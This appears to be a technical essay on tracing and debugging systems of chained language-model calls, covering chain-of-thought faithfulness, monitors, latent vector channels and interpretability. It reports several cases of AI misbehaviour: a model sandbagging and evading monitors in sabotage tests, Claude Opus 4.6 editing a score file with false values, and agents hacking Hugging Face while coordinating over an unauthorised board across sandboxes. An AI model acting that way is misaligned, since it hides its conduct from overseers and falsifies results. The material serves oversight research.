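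An agent that can delegate work to subagents with separate contexts may not keep information separate in practice. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) found that GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and a Qwen model delegated work only sporadically, and sometimes gave a subagent the exact original question. That subagent would then also see any misleading suggestion in the question.

Some results on retrieval systems can be mistaken for evidence against decomposition. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports that splitting queries lowered "faithfulness" from 0.778 to 0.645. In that paper, "faithfulness" means that the retrieved passages support the answer, so the drop does not show whether written reasoning reflects what determined the answer.

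### Repairing a system by reading its traces

In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) used readable traces to improve programs that answer questions about scientific papers. They ran a simple program on papers with known answers, opened the failed runs in a trace viewer, looked for the step that had gone wrong, rewrote it and repeated. On papers held back for testing, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a medical trial and from 53% to 70% at reporting how well participants kept to their treatment. On questions about language-processing papers, it rose from 38% to 69%.

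In the treatment task, most errors were claims that a paper did not mention adherence when it did. The traces showed that in all 51 of these cases, the selection step had picked a different paragraph, so the answering step never received the relevant one. Reppert and colleagues confirmed this diagnosis by supplying the right paragraph without changing the answering step, which raised accuracy to 77%.

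The traces also led the researchers to correct their account of their own program. They had added steps that decided whether a trial used a placebo by listing the groups of participants and checking each one, as they did when reading such papers. Accuracy reached 98%, but nearly all of the improvement came from a different part of the program that asked about each paragraph separately. A simple keyword search reached 94%. For the placebo descriptions, there were only 20 test cases, and correct answers rose from 5 to 13.

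The researchers could tell from the trace that the selection step was at fault, but not why its small ranking model chose the wrong paragraph. They could still fix the program by replacing the ranking method.

### What written reasoning leaves out

When a step is a model call that writes out its reasoning, the reasoning in the trace may not explain how the model reached its answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C", and checking whether the model mentions the hint when the hint changes its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) summarises one such study, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The paper also describes silent errors, where the written steps contain a mistake but the final answer is right, so something other than those steps must have produced it.

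The percentages depend heavily on the test. In *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time. The paper suggests that the difference arose because its hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and its judge counted a broader range of statements as acknowledgement.

This difference changes what a monitor can conclude from silence. Suppose that an improper cue decides 20% of a judge's verdicts, and that the reasoning never mentions a cue that had no effect. With an acknowledgement rate of 39%, the probability that a cue decided a verdict whose reasoning mentions none is

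$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.61}{0.2 \times 0.61 + 0.8} \approx 0.13.$$

With a rate of 74.8%, it is 0.06. Silence therefore lowers the probability from 20% to 13% or 6%, depending on the rate, and a developer who has not measured the rate for their own model and cues cannot know which figure is closer.

A model's written reasoning can mislead even when the prompt contains no planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent argument each time. Preliminary evidence pointed to a bias towards "yes" or "no" that was not stated in the arguments. Someone reading either reply alone could miss the problem, but a program can make both calls and compare the answers. If both are yes, at least one argument is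 wrong, though the comparison doesn't identify what caused the error.

Detecting misbehaviour from what a model writes may be getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable in this sense than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes evaded internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. Most of the findings come from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do when told to but give little indication of how often it would do so in normal use.

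The overview also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If the flagging relied on written reasoning, this figure is hard to interpret, because lower monitorability could also reduce the number of flags. If two models misbehave equally often, a monitor that catches 80% of one model's misbehaviour and 40% of the other's will flag the second model half as often. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

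Some of the computation may also move out of the text. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly. The safety experts it interviewed worried less about Astra's reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) states that in its looped models the internal states produce the answer, and that any written reasoning is a readout of those states.

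### Readable text with unexpected effects

Even a string with no hidden content can affect the next call in ways that a reader would not predict. For example, readable trivia about honey and dolphins lowered GPT-5 Mini's mathematics score.

Subliminal learning is a stranger case that arises in training. In the basic experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers prompt one model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, sometimes acquires the preference, although cats never appear in the data. Researchers have found the effect in several models, but its scope is in dispute. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights.

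A model call in the help desk reads a prompt but does not change the model's weights, so these experiments do not show that a summary could pass on a hidden trait. They are more relevant to methods like STaR, which fine-tune a model on model-written text. Filtering that text for correct answers would not remove a trait unrelated to the answers.

### Agents that exchange vectors

The other premise, that all information passes between agents as strings, is false for systems whose agents exchange internal vectors. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of these systems, distinguishes several kinds of vector that agents can send. The most common in recent designs is the *KV cache*, which holds the numbers that a network computes for each token it reads and then reuses to generate text. According to *KVMARK* (2026), sending the cache preserves the sender's internal representations, which a text message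 discards.

A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 16 bits, but the cache holds about a million bits for the same token in a network with 32 layers that each store 2,048 16-bit numbers per token. As in Bai and Eisner's system, the cached numbers can also leak parts of the sender's prompt that the sender never wrote down.

A probabilistic program can still describe such a system. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) gives the receiver's reply the distribution

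$$p(y \mid X_R, \tilde C_R),$$

where $X_R$ is the receiver's own input and $\tilde C_R$ is the sender's cache, converted to fit the receiver. The cache takes the place of the string as a variable. Interventions still work too. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers replace the hidden message and leave the receiver's context unchanged. The engineer loses the ability to read the variable and judge whether it is right.

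Interventions matter more here because a good final score does not prove that the agents communicated. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) tests whether a message's presence, identity and example-specific content each make a difference. If the help desk passed its summaries as vectors, an engineer could replace the vector given to the drafting call with one from another customer's report. If the answers remained just as accurate, the original vector would not be conveying anything useful about the customer.

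It is unclear whether developers have much reason to switch from text to vectors. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) claims better accuracy, fewer tokens and faster output than text-based systems. But *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study in which vectors matched text and never outperformed it, and describes text as the only channel in deployed systems of this kind. The hidden reasoning state that some services preserve between requests is a partial exception to this.

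### Why a call chose its output

Resampling sentences and replacing parts of a prompt can show which text a reply depends on, but researchers have to look at the network's activations to learn what it did with that text. Activations sometimes contain more information than the written reasoning. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a study in which simple classifiers, applied to a model's activations before it had written any reasoning, predicted its use of a hint as well as a monitor that read all of the reasoning. Classifiers applied after the reasoning did better than the monitor. The classifiers predict whether a model will use a hint, but they do not show how it does so.

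Circuit tracing, a method Anthropic researchers published in 2025, helps explain how a model produces its output. It approximates parts of the network using features that are easier to interpret, then graphs how those features influenced one another and the output on one prompt. For a help-desk draft, the graph might link a mention of an update to a feature for software faults, and link that feature to the word "restart". Because the approximation is incomplete, researchers check the graph by changing the features in the original network.

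Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents a method that covers more ground with less detail. It produces a list of words that the model is disposed to use at some point, whether or not it ever writes them. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calls the method the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, it computes

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t,$$

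where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The derivative measures how a small change there would alter the final layer at the same position or a later one. The average runs over positions in a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the network's usual last step gives a ranking of words.

In one test, the prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" ranked highly partway through the network, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This replacement intervenes on an intermediate value, as supplying a different summary does, but here the value never existed as text.

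Another test shows why a readout needs to be checked with such a swap. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Only some of the tasks depended on the pattern, even though it was present in all of them.

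The method could reveal things about a call that are missing from its reply. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" ranked highly while it typed the false values. Similarly, if the help desk's check had replied "ok" to a draft despite signs of a problem, the word "error" might rank highly. But the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as approximate and incomplete. The patterns account for less than a tenth of the network's activity, so a missing word is weak evidence that the model did not use the concept. Developers who rent a model also usually don't receive its activations, so they can't apply the lens themselves.

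### Joining the two levels

Some studies already combine changes to text with measurements inside the network. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts individual reasoning steps and analyses how the internal states respond. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removes features that the reasoning and the answer share, then measures how far the probability of the answer falls. In Gemma 2 2B, the fall shrank to about half in the early layers and recovered by the last ones, but it stayed stable in Qwen models. Both papers study the smallest cascade, in which a model reasons and then answers.

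*Causal abstraction* offers a general way to connect the levels. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the simple model has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. For the drafting call, the simple model might say that the summary determines a fault and the fault determines the advice. To test it, a researcher takes summary $a$, about a failed update, and summary $b$, about an expired password. They run the call on $a$ but replace the activations that supposedly represent the fault, $h$, with those from $b$. If the simple model is right, then

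$$p(\text{advice} \mid a,\; h \leftarrow h_b) = p(\text{advice} \mid \text{fault in } b),$$

where the advice is a meaning class and not an exact text. The spider experiment is one successful case of such a test. A convincing result would need many pairs, including pairs with the same fault, where the swap should change nothing.

The same idea determines when a program can safely replace strings with a few classes, as the help-desk calculations do with "right" and "wrong" summaries. Suppose the simplified version of each of the $n$ calls in a chain predicts the probability of any set of output classes to within $\varepsilon$, for every possible wording of the call's input. Then the errors add up as in the union bound, so the simplified program's final probabilities are within $n\varepsilon$ of the real ones. This condition is hard to meet because a single oddly worded summary can violate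 it, and no one can test every wording. Knowing which activations a call relies on could help researchers test the wordings most likely to violate it.

### Messages outside the program

All of this assumes that the program lists every channel between the calls. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated on a shared message board that no one had authorised. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Greenblatt's summary in the same report, about 1,200 agents used the channel, each from its own sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the others.

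The message board was readable, but a dependency graph drawn from the intended design would have omitted it. The graph would have shown the sandboxes as separate runs with no arrows between them, so any calculation based on it would have treated the agents as independent. The error can be large. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way to cheat. If 1,200 agents are isolated, an average of 1.2 will cheat. If they share what they find and all use it, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds a way, so the average rises to about 840.

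Static analysis would not have found the missing arrows, because it follows the program's code, not everything the agents' tools can reach. LLMbda's labels have the same limit, since they protect only data that passes through its interpreter. Once engineers know about a channel, they can record every read and write as a variable in the trace, then rerun the agents with the channel blocked to measure how much it mattered. To find an unknown channel, they have to monitor the network and storage around the agents as well as their prompts.
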